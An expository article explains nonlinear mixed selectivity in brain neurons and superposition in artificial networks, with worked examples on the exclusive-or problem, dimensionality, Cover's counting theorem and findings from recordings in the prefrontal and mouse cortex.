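# Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity and Superposition: Two Explanations of Neurons That Respond to Several Features

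## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to several features?

Neurons in the brain and in artificial neural networks often respond to several things with no obvious connection between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour, a single cell may respond differently to the same picture when the rule an animal is following changes.

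Neuroscientists explain many cells that respond to several features by nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that each cell responds to particular combinations of features. When cells in a population are tuned to different combinations, a simple downstream cell can make many more distinctions than it could if each cell responded to only one feature. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained artificial networks, explain many of the neurons they study by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Because most features are absent from most inputs, several can share the same neurons and rarely interfere with each other.

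### Neurons and directions

An activity vector is a list of the activity of every neuron in a population at one moment. In a brain, the numbers are usually firing rates in spikes per second, and in an artificial network they are the outputs of the neurons in one layer. Two neurons firing at 5 and 2 spikes per second give the vector (5, 2), which is a point on a plane with one axis for each neuron. A hundred neurons give a point in a space with a hundred axes, which can't be drawn, but the geometry works the same way. The number of neurons is called the width of the population or layer.

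The simplest way for other neurons to use this activity is a linear readout, in which a downstream unit multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no answer, it then compares the total with a threshold. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the vector (5, 2) gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, which is above a threshold of 4, so the answer is yes. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, consider biological neurons to be complex enough to do at least this. On the sheet of paper, the threshold is a straight line that separates every yes from every no, and with three neurons it becomes a plane.

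The weights (0.6, 0.8) also define a direction in activity space. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Studying what one neuron responds to therefore means examining only one of infinitely many directions, and the network may represent the quantity of interest along a different one.

The axes deserve special attention in some layers but not in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Rotating the whole embedding space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would produce an identical model with completely different axes. Most layers of neurons do not allow this, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, often the ReLU, which leaves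 positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The paper calls the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. Features have some reason to line up with single neurons there, but they may not do so.

How closely features line up with individual neurons in practice is still an open question. Many interpretability researchers have stopped using single neurons to study language models and now use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express activity vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons can serve as a feature basis as sparse as the directions a sparse autoencoder learns.

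### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Suppose an experimenter controls two quantities, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. For example, *a* might represent which of two pictures appears on a screen, and *b* which of two rules the animal must follow. These quantities are called task variables, and each combination of their values is called a condition, so this experiment has four conditions. The table gives the firing rates of four invented neurons in spikes per second.

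| Condition | Neuron 1: 10*a* | Neuron 2: 10*b* | Neuron 3: 4*a* + 6*b* | Neuron 4: 10*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Neurons 1 and 2 have pure selectivity, since each depends on one task variable only. Neuron 3 has linear mixed selectivity: its response is a sum of a contribution from *a* and a contribution from *b*. Neuron 4 has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Switching on *a* alone adds nothing to its firing, and neither does switching on *b* alone, so adding up the separate contributions predicts silence when both are on. The neuron fires at 10 instead. What remains after the separate contributions are added up is the interaction term, and for two variables with two values each it is

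*r*(1,1) − *r*(1,0) − *r*(0,1) + *r*(0,0),

where *r*(1,0) is the response when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and so on. For neuron 3 this comes to 10 − 4 − 6 + 0 = 0, and for neuron 4 to 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10. Neurons 3 and 4 behave identically in the first and last rows of the table, so an experiment that only ever switched the two variables on and off together could not tell them apart.

A more intuitive way to apply the same test is to check whether the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. Changing *a* shifts neuron 3's firing rate by 4 spikes per second whatever *b* is, but shifts neuron 4's by either 0 or 10, depending on *b*. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) applies this comparison to cells recorded during a navigation task in which an animal had to combine a remembered sample cue with a later test cue. The difference in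 activity between the two test cues depended on which sample cue the animal had seen. On average, the mixed cells were about six times as active on one type of trial as on the others, so they roughly resemble neuron 4.

A simple threshold is enough to produce such a cell. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 10 whenever *a* is on and another 10 whenever *b* is on, and fires only by the amount that its total input exceeds 10. Either input alone just reaches the threshold and produces no firing, while the two together exceed it by 10, which gives the responses of neuron 4. Tye and colleagues point out that the ordinary curve relating a biological neuron's input to its firing rate is usually nonlinear enough to have this effect, and that dendrites and synapses add further nonlinearities.

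Real recordings are noisy, so neuroscientists classify neurons by regression. They fit the firing rate with the equation

*r* = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*b* + β₃*ab*

and ask which coefficients differ reliably from zero. If only β₁ does, the neuron has pure selectivity for *a*. If β₁ and β₂ both do, the selectivity is mixed. The product term *ab* carries the interaction, and the neuron counts as nonlinear when including that term gives significantly better predictions on data left out of the fit.

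The label depends on which variables the experimenter chose. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to praise in an email and also to spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity when described by those two variables. But if its firing follows the total amount of praise, it can equally be described as having pure selectivity for praise. Both descriptions are correct, and no further recording would settle which is better. Usage also varies. The 2022 review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* uses "mixed selectivity" to mean only the nonlinear kind, which hides the difference between neurons 3 and 4.

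### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated features. The term describes this observation without implying a cause. Olah and colleagues checked whether the cat-and-car neuron was responding to some subtle property that cats and cars might share. They used feature visualization, which generates images that excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element.

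Superposition, on the other hand, is a claim about how a whole layer stores information. It starts from the assumption that features correspond to directions. If feature *i* has strength *fᵢ* and direction *wᵢ*, the activity vector is the sum

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ.

When the number of features *n* is larger than the width of the layer, their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, just as no more than two directions on a sheet of paper can be. Some features must then overlap, so a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, an error called interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count overlap as superposition only if a single decoder, a fixed procedure for reading the features back, recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Without that condition,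 a layer that scrambled its features beyond recovery would also count as superposition.

Superposition leads us to expect polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues show this with a layer of two neurons that stores two features, one on each axis. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees puts the first feature along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's activity then changes with both features, so both neurons are polysemantic by the usual inspection. The features are still not in superposition, because there are no more features than neurons, the two directions are at right angles, and a linear readout recovers each feature exactly.

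*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives further examples, including a small network that multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*. A natural solution uses the identity *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4 and approximates each square with ReLU neurons. Someone probing those neurons one input at a time would find some that fire when *x* is large and also when *y* is large, and might well call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough room to represent both separately. By the definitions above, a ReLU neuron that fires once *x* + *y* passes a threshold has nonlinear mixed selectivity for *x* and *y*. A comment on the essay suggests another possibility, that the observer may fail to recognise a single feature. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics might find a direction that tracks entropy,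 notice that it rises with heat and also when two gases mix, and conclude that it represented two unrelated things. The essay still holds that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemantic neurons seen in practice.

### Task variables and sparse features

Mixed selectivity is also described in terms of task variables, which have a value on every trial, whereas superposition is described in terms of sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. In a task, there is always a picture on the screen and a rule in force. But few sentences mention a dog, so a network reading text may read many sentences before its "mentions a dog" feature is active again.

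Combinations of balanced task variables occur far more often than combinations of sparse features. With two binary task variables, each of the four conditions makes up a quarter of the trials. Two independent features that are each present in 1 percent of inputs occur together in only about one input in 10,000. This frequency matters to both explanations, because nonlinear mixed selectivity is a response to combinations, and superposition causes interference when features with overlapping directions are active together.

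Some of this contrast depends on how the features are described. The Alignment Forum essay uses the example of a library in which every book has a language and a genre, which are variables that always have a value. The same books can also be described by yes-or-no features, such as "this book is in English" or "this book is fantasy", each of which is false for many books. But if the books are evenly split among only four languages, each language feature is true of a quarter of the library, which is not very sparse. Most of the features become rare only when the variables have a great many possible values, and the description then contains a great many features.

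The independence of features is also an assumption. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings where features are sparse and uncorrelated. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. Neuroscientists choose their task variables, whereas interpretability researchers usually have to discover the features and argue that the network represents them.

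### Where the terms come from

Neuroscience News' *Brain Flexibility* traces the idea behind mixed selectivity to 2000, when neuroscientists Earl Miller and John Duncan had to defend a surprising result from recordings in Miller's laboratory. About 30 percent of neurons in the prefrontal cortex seemed to be involved when animals sorted images into categories. Sceptics who thought each neuron had its own job could not see why the brain would use so many for one task. Miller and Duncan answered that the same neurons might take part in many tasks.

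*Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics* (Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues, 2010) used the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to combinations of a sensory stimulus and an inner mental state, such as the current rule. The model in the paper needed such neurons to perform tasks that depend on context, and it reproduced several aspects of activity recorded from monkeys. A 2013 study then analysed recordings that Miller and Melissa Warden had made while monkeys memorised two pictures and their order. According to MIT News' *Complex brain function depends on flexibility*, the theory at first met resistance because it went against the hope of understanding the brain by finding the one thing each neuron does. One of the scientists who wrote Tye and colleagues' article was accused at a major meeting of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

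Interpretability researchers developed their terms by studying image networks. According to the Alignment Forum essay, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in these networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Zoom In* described polysemantic neurons in 2020 and named superposition as the presumed cause, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind today's language models. The word "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, where, the essay notes, it meant something closer to features not lining up with the axes along which they are observed. That is nearer to what interpretability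 researchers now call polysemanticity.

By then, researchers had begun to connect the two literatures. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers should borrow methods from neuroscience, and their list of research topics that the two communities share includes "Mixed selectivity / Polysemanticity".

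## How does nonlinear mixing let a linear readout do more?

Neurons with pure selectivity can carry complete information about a task. If one cell fires when *a* is 1 and another fires when *b* is 1, their activity identifies the condition exactly, and a cell tuned to a combination of the two adds no information. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) argues that the information also has to be in a form that downstream cells can use. The retina, for example, contains all the information needed to recognise an object, but extracting it takes the whole visual system. Nonlinear mixing changes the form of the information, so that a weighted sum and a threshold can pick out groups of conditions that they could not pick out from purely selective neurons alone.

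### The exclusive-or problem

Tye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds a banana or a strawberry. A food that another mouse has eaten is probably safe, so the mouse should eat the fruit if it matches the smell and leave it otherwise. Let *a* be 1 if the breath smelled of strawberry and *b* be 1 if the fruit is a strawberry. A neuron that signals "do not eat" should fire when exactly one of the two variables is 1, a function called exclusive-or.

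Suppose this neuron is a linear readout whose inputs all have pure or linear mixed selectivity. A weighted sum of such additive inputs is itself additive, so the readout's total is

*T*(*a*,*b*) = *c* + *ua* + *vb*

for some numbers *c*, *u* and *v*. The totals for the two mismatches, *T*(1,0) and *T*(0,1), add up to 2*c* + *u* + *v*. So do the totals for the two matches, *T*(0,0) and *T*(1,1). But exclusive-or requires both mismatch totals to be above the threshold and both match totals to be at or below it, which would make the first sum larger than the second. No choice of weights can do this, and neither can any number of extra additive neurons.

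A labelling assigns yes or no to every condition. Four conditions have 2⁴ = 16 labellings, and a linear readout of an additive population can produce 14 of them. Of these, two give the same answer for every condition, four follow one variable or its opposite, and eight single out one condition from the other three. The readout cannot produce exclusive-or or its reverse, which is the "eat" signal.

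Suppose the population gains one neuron that fires at 1 when both variables are on and at 0 otherwise, a scaled-down version of neuron 4 in the earlier table. A linear readout can then solve the problem with weights of 1 and 1 on the original neurons, −2 on the new one, and a threshold of 0.5.

| *a* | *b* | AND neuron | *a* + *b* − 2 × AND | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
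| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The same three neurons make all 16 labellings possible. Write the desired output in each condition as *y*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Give *a* the weight *y*(1,0) − *y*(0,0), give *b* the weight *y*(0,1) − *y*(0,0), and give the AND neuron the weight

*y*(1,1) − *y*(1,0) − *y*(0,1) + *y*(0,0).

The total is then *y* − *y*(0,0) in every condition, so a threshold of 0.5 − *y*(0,0) gives the right answers. The AND neuron's weight is the interaction term of the desired output, which the additive neurons can't produce.

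The pure neurons place the four conditions at the corners of a flat square, with the two matches at opposite corners. No straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Adding a neuron with linear mixed selectivity tilts the square in space but leaves it flat. Adding the AND neuron lifts one corner out of the square's plane, which turns the square into a tetrahedron, and a plane can divide the corners of a tetrahedron in any way. Other nonlinear neurons also work, such as the one Tye and colleagues use, which fires at 1 − *ab* and so is silent only when both variables are on.

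Miller and Fusi (2013), in *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind*, solve the same problem for pairs of pictures. They add that once an animal has the mixed neurons, it can learn a new rule by changing only the readout weights.

### Counting dimensions

With two binary variables, a linear readout of the additive population can't produce 2 of the 16 labellings, and the share it misses grows quickly as variables are added. Sequence A000609 in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the number of labellings that a linear readout can produce from binary variables without mixing. The last column of the table gives the separability, which is the share of all labellings that a linear readout can produce.

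| Binary variables | Conditions | All labellings | Possible without mixing | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

The reason is that additive neurons have low dimensionality, meaning that their mean activity vectors across conditions span few independent directions. To see how few, write out one neuron's responses in all the conditions as a list. An additive neuron's list consists of a baseline plus an adjustment for the value of each variable. One value of each variable can serve as the reference and need no adjustment, so a variable with *k* values contributes *k* − 1 adjustments. Every additive neuron's list is therefore a combination of the same few basic lists, and the dimensionality of the population is at most

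1 + (*k*₁ − 1) + (*k*₂ − 1) + … + (*k*ₙ − 1).

The 1 stands for the baseline, which a readout can always supply by shifting its threshold. Tye and colleagues leave it out, so they count two dimensions for the square and three for the tetrahedron. This formula and the counts below include it, so they give three and four.

Enough interaction terms remove the restriction, so the lists can take any form and the dimensionality can rise to the number of conditions. For two variables with *k* values each, Fusi and colleagues give limits of 2*k* − 1 dimensions without nonlinear mixing and *k*² with it. With ten values each, the limits are 19 and 100.

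The dimensionality of neural activity cannot exceed the number of conditions, however many neurons an experimenter records, so a simple task always produces low-dimensional activity. The number of distinct conditions can also be hard to determine. Fusi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an animal reaches for targets at 27 locations. If neighbouring directions are so similar that three in a row produce about the same neural response, there are only about nine distinct conditions, and the dimensionality is at most about nine.

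### From dimensions to labellings

The number of labellings a linear readout can produce grows at least exponentially with the dimensionality of the population's activity. If the activity spans *d* dimensions, counting the baseline, then some *d* of the conditions have linearly independent activity vectors, and we can choose readout weights to produce any totals we want in those conditions. We can therefore label each of them yes or no separately, which gives at least 2ᵈ different labellings, whatever the readout does in the remaining conditions.

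Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives an exact count for *p* points in general position, which means that every set of *d* of their vectors is independent. When *p* is at least *d*, the number of labellings is

*N* = 2 × [C(*p*−1, 0) + C(*p*−1, 1) + … + C(*p*−1, *d*−1)],

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *m*. The theorem now carries Cover's name, though Cover traced the proof to the mathematician Schläfli.

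Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the counting formula by adding points one at a time. When a new point is added, each labelling of the existing points that a plane can produce yields either one or two new labellings. It yields two if some plane that produces it can also pass through the new point, because shifting that plane slightly can put the new point on either side. Otherwise, it yields one. Requiring the plane to pass through a fixed point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that yield two is the count for the old points in *d* − 1 dimensions. Adding this number to the old count gives the new count, and repeating the step gives the formula.

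For the square, with *p* = 4 and *d* = 3, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as before. For three binary variables it gives 128, but the true number is 104. The conditions are now the corners of a cube, which are not in general position because the four corners of each face lie in one plane.

With 16 conditions in general position, a linear readout can produce 3,882 of the 65,536 possible labellings in five dimensions, or about 6 percent. It can produce exactly half of them in eight dimensions and all of them in 16. The fraction is always one half when there are twice as many conditions as dimensions, so Cover described a linear threshold unit as having a capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight.

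Neuroscientists also use this relationship in reverse to estimate dimensionality from recordings. They count the labellings a linear readout can carry out, *N*c, and take *d* = log₂(*N*c). This is exact when every labelling works, because with *p* conditions *N*c is then 2ᵖ and *d* equals *p*. When some labellings fail, the formula overestimates the dimensionality. The additive square has three dimensions, but the formula gives log₂(14), or about 3.8. Four binary variables without mixing span five dimensions, but the formula gives log₂(1,882), or about 10.9. A value below the maximum is therefore better read as a measure of what a readout can do than as a count of dimensions.

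Noise can also inflate the count. Random variation between trials pushes the points of a flat square slightly out of their plane, so a readout fitted to those trials may appear to solve exclusive-or. Fusi and colleagues therefore describe counting only the labellings that still work on trials left out of the fitting.

### Why neurons must mix differently

Nonlinear mixing raises dimensionality only as far as the neurons differ from one another. With three binary variables, additive neurons span at most four dimensions and there are eight conditions. A thousand neurons that all compute *a* AND *b* add a single dimension between them, because their lists of responses are identical. Reaching eight takes three more independent kinds of response, which AND neurons for *a* and *c*, for *b* and *c*, and for all three variables together would supply. A readout that has to fire whenever an odd number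 of the variables are on needs all of them:

*a* + *b* + *c* − 2*ab* − 2*ac* − 2*bc* + 4*abc*.

Fusi and colleagues accordingly treat diversity as a second requirement alongside nonlinear mixing.

Diverse responses can be orderly. Suppose a population has one neuron for each condition, and each neuron fires only in its own condition. Such neurons are often called grandmother cells, after a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Each condition's activity vector points along its own axis, so the dimensionality equals the number of conditions. The readout is also easy to build, with a weight of 1 from every cell whose condition calls for a yes and 0 from the rest. Like neuron 4, these cells have nonlinear mixed selectivity. We therefore can't tell from high dimensionality alone whether each neuron responds in many conditions or just one.

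Grandmother cells and neurons that each respond in many conditions differ more when conditions outnumber neurons. Twenty binary variables have 1,048,576 conditions, and 10,000 grandmother cells would all be silent in about 99 percent of them. 10,000 neurons of the second kind could still produce distinct patterns in far more of the conditions, although they could not reach the maximum dimensionality either.

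A population also doesn't need every possible mixture to perform one difficult task. Tye and colleagues point out that a network trained on a single task may develop only the few kinds of mixed neuron that the task requires, and its dimensionality may stay low. In the mouse example, one AND neuron is enough. A wide variety of mixtures is most useful when the task can't be predicted in advance, or when an animal switches between many tasks. However, this variety makes generalisation to new situations worse, and *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) treats random nonlinear mixing as the standard model of a code with this trade-off.

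### Mixing from random connections

Random wiring can produce a variety of mixed neurons, so evolution or learning doesn't have to build each one for its purpose. Suppose three neurons receive *a* and *b* through randomly chosen weights, and each neuron's firing rate is the amount by which its total input exceeds 0.5.

| Neuron | Weight on *a* | Weight on *b* | Response (0,0) | Response (1,0) | Response (0,1) | Response (1,1) | Interaction term |
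|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity, and each responds differently. A readout with weights of 2 on A, 2 on B and −4.5 on C gives totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 solves exclusive-or. Nobody chose the neurons to solve this problem, and other readout weights would give any of the other 15 labellings.

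The random weights and the threshold are both necessary. Without the threshold, the three neurons would be additive, and without mixing, each would depend on only one variable. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (2025) separates nonlinear mixed selectivity into the same two steps, a linear mixing of inputs followed by a nonlinear transformation. The threshold also has to fall within the range of a neuron's total input. If the input is above the threshold in every condition, the neuron stays additive, and if it is always below, the neuron never fires.

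According to Tye and colleagues, Frank Rosenblatt was probably the first to see the importance of mixing. The original version of his perceptron, an early learning machine, had an intermediate layer with random connections to the inputs. This layer let a simple readout separate the inputs. Echo state and liquid state machines later used random connections in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back onto one another. Tye and colleagues credit Rigotti and colleagues with first explicitly linking nonlinear mixed selectivity to higher dimensionality.

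Support vector machines, a widely used method for sorting data into classes, rely on the same principle. They separate classes with a plane, and when the original data don't allow this they move the data into a space with more dimensions. Cover had already shown that the counting theorem still applies after such a move, for instance when products of the original measurements join the list of inputs. The product *ab* is exactly what the AND neuron computes. A support vector machine usually avoids calculating the extra dimensions by using a kernel, a formula for comparing two data points as if they were already in the larger space. For points (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′), one common kernel is

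(1 + *aa*′ + *bb*′)².

Multiplying this out gives, among other terms, 2(*ab*)(*a*′*b*′), which compares the product *ab* for one point with *a*′*b*′ for the other. Tye and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to a simple network with a very large intermediate layer of nonlinear units. A brain can't use this shortcut, so it needs actual neurons to do the mixing.

Random wiring can work with fairly few of those neurons. In the model that Rigotti and colleagues built for tasks with changing rules, a randomly connected network needed on average only three times as many neurons as one designed for the task. The required number of neurons grew in proportion to the number of events and mental states, provided each neuron responded to a large share of the events. But according to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020), random networks use many more neurons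 than necessary to build a full code for combinations of nearly all the variables at once.

Mixing could also happen within the branches of a single neuron. Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, calculated how often randomly wired inputs from several groups of active cells would land close together on the same dendrite. With 100 cells in each group and 100,000 receiving neurons, inputs from three or four different groups were likely to do so somewhere in four of the six network configurations tested. These neighboring inputs make the whole neuron selective for the combination only if the dendrite's response is strongly nonlinear and background activity is low.

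Random connections may not account for all the mixing in real brains. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017), in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, simulated a layer of prefrontal neurons in which each cell received connections of random strength from about a quarter of the input cells. Many of the simulated cells had nonlinear mixed selectivity without any learning, but significantly fewer than in recordings from monkeys. Adding simple Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, raised the model's mixed selectivity to the recorded level.

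## Do neurons in the brain mix in the way this account requires?

For nonlinear mixing to make a readout flexible, many neurons must have nonlinear mixed selectivity, and they must respond to a variety of feature combinations. A later stage of the brain must also use the extra dimensions this mixing creates, or they would be only a by-product. Recordings from monkeys and mice show many diverse mixed responses in some tasks and few in others. There is less evidence that the brain uses these responses.

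### Twenty-four conditions in the prefrontal cortex

The best-known test is a 2013 analysis of 237 neurons, which Miller and Warden had recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys while the monkeys memorised pictures of two objects. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects, waited, saw one of the other three, and waited again. In the recognition task, the monkey then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, the monkey saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered in the order they had appeared. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

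A large proportion of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to a particular object when it came first, and did so more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after a particular first object.

To measure how much information such interactions carry, the researchers removed what they called classical selectivity. A neuron is classically selective for the task if its average firing rate over all twelve pairs of objects differs between recognition and recall. The researchers added noise that made the two averages equal but kept the differences between individual conditions. A decoder reading the whole population could still identify the task. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial but rose as the monkey saw more objects, approaching the accuracy for the unaltered data,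 which peaked near 100 percent. The identities of the two objects could also still be decoded after the same treatment.

A linear readout can identify the task in 23 of the 24 conditions even if every neuron has the same average response in both tasks. It can't be right in all 24, because its total must also have the same average in both tasks. Suppose the total is 0 in all twelve recall conditions, 1 in eleven of the recognition conditions and −11 in the twelfth. Both averages are 0, and a threshold of 0.5 gets only that last condition wrong. With four conditions per task, a readout can get 7 of 8 right in the same way. Before any object has appeared, there is only one condition per task, so equal averages leave no difference for a readout to use. This fits the rise in accuracy over the trial.

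The researchers then estimated dimensionality from how many labellings a linear readout could produce. In the delay after the first object, when there were only eight conditions, the estimate reached 8. In the delay after the second object it reached 24, so a readout could produce practically all of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) labellings. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and matching noise gave fewer than 8, about as expected, since additive neurons can have at most 8 dimensions (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) for variables with four, four and two values.

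The researchers reached the figure of 24 dimensions only after enlarging the population of 237 recorded neurons by resampling. For example, they could take a neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D and create a new neuron with the same responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that this procedure added no artificial dimensions, and the objects were arbitrary, so it is a reasonable way to estimate the dimensionality of a larger population. But it assumes that neurons with the relabelled preferences exist. The estimate also can't exceed the number of conditions, which was 24, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the population could reach hundreds of dimensions or hardly any more than 24.

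The researchers ruled out grandmother cells as the source of this dimensionality. They found that activity was fairly dense, with neurons responding across many conditions, and that the most selective cells contributed little to the result.

### Mistakes and what they reveal

The researchers also compared correct trials with error trials. They used only the recall task, because the monkeys made too few mistakes in the other one, and only the 121 neurons with enough error trials, which left 12 conditions. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, although a decoder trained on correct trials could identify both objects just as well on error trials. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but nearly disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. Changes in average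 firing rate or in the variability of single neurons did not explain the difference.

We would expect this pattern if the monkey's choice depended on nonlinear mixing. A lapse of attention could also produce it, by disturbing the mixed responses and, separately, the circuits that choose where to look. The researchers suggest that signals unrelated to the task may have varied too much on error trials, and they argue on theoretical grounds that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such variation than purely selective ones. If so, the loss of dimensionality could be a sensitive sign that the monkey was distracted without causing its mistake. The correlation also doesn't show how many dimensions the animal needs, since recalling two objects in order takes only a few of the 4,096 possible labellings of 12 conditions. A stronger test would be to weaken the nonlinear interactions without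 changing average firing rates, and check whether mistakes become more common.

Not every study has found this drop on error trials. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from two monkeys that saw a white square and, three seconds later, a second one. The monkeys had to keep looking at the centre of the screen if the squares had appeared in the same place, and otherwise look at the second square. A neuron counted as nonlinear if its preference for certain locations depended on whether the square was the first or the second. The researchers measured this interaction with an F statistic, which averages about 1 when there is no interaction. In the prefrontal cortex the mean was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that mixing was so low even on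 correct trials that this may have hidden a decline.

Significant interactions appeared in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 percent) and 29 of 654 posterior parietal neurons (4.4 percent). The test had a significance level of 5 percent, so about one neuron in twenty would pass by chance. The parietal figure is no higher than that, and the prefrontal figure is only modestly higher. The difference between the regions looks more secure, because it remained significant when the researchers compared samples with equal amounts of ordinary selectivity, although it shrank to 8.6 against 6.6 percent in one such comparison. Prefrontal mixing also grew within a session, from a mean F of 0.99 to 1.15, as the monkeys learned where a nonmatching square was likely to appear and their performance improved.

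The results differ from those of the 2013 study partly because Dang and colleagues counted neurons whose interactions were individually significant, whereas a population's dimensionality can be high even when each neuron contributes only a weak interaction. The choice of variables probably also matters. To solve this task, the monkey has to combine the location of the first square with the location of the second, much as the mouse in the exclusive-or problem has to combine a smell with a fruit. The analysis could not measure that interaction because nonmatching squares always appeared at the same reference location. It measured the interaction between location and order instead. Even so, Dang and colleagues point to other experiments that found few nonlinear neurons, and they conclude that nonlinear mixing is not the only way a brain represents a complex task.

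### Looking for groups of similar neurons

Studies of one or two regions can't show how common diverse responses are across the brain. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, by Posani, Wang and colleagues (preprint November 2024, published in *Nature* July 2026), examines this question in the mouse cortex. It uses the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions. The organisation is a group of laboratories that train mice on the same task and share the data. In the task, a stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The stimulus appears on the left 80 percent of the time in some blocks of trials, and on the right 80 percent of the time in others.

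Neuroscientists call a population categorical when its neurons fall into groups with similar response profiles. Such groups would limit the population's dimensionality.

To test for such groups, the researchers fitted each neuron's activity with eight variables, including the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice and whisker movements, the reward and the current block. This gave each neuron eight numbers, one for how strongly it responded to each variable, which they treated as a point in an eight-dimensional space. They divided the points into clusters with a standard algorithm and used a silhouette score to measure how much closer neurons were to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Clustering algorithms will divide any set of points, even one with no real groups, so the researchers repeated the procedure on artificial neurons drawn from a single bell-shaped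 distribution with the same mean and correlations. They counted a region as categorical only if its real neurons scored significantly higher than the artificial ones.

Three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a region's clustering and its place in the hierarchy.

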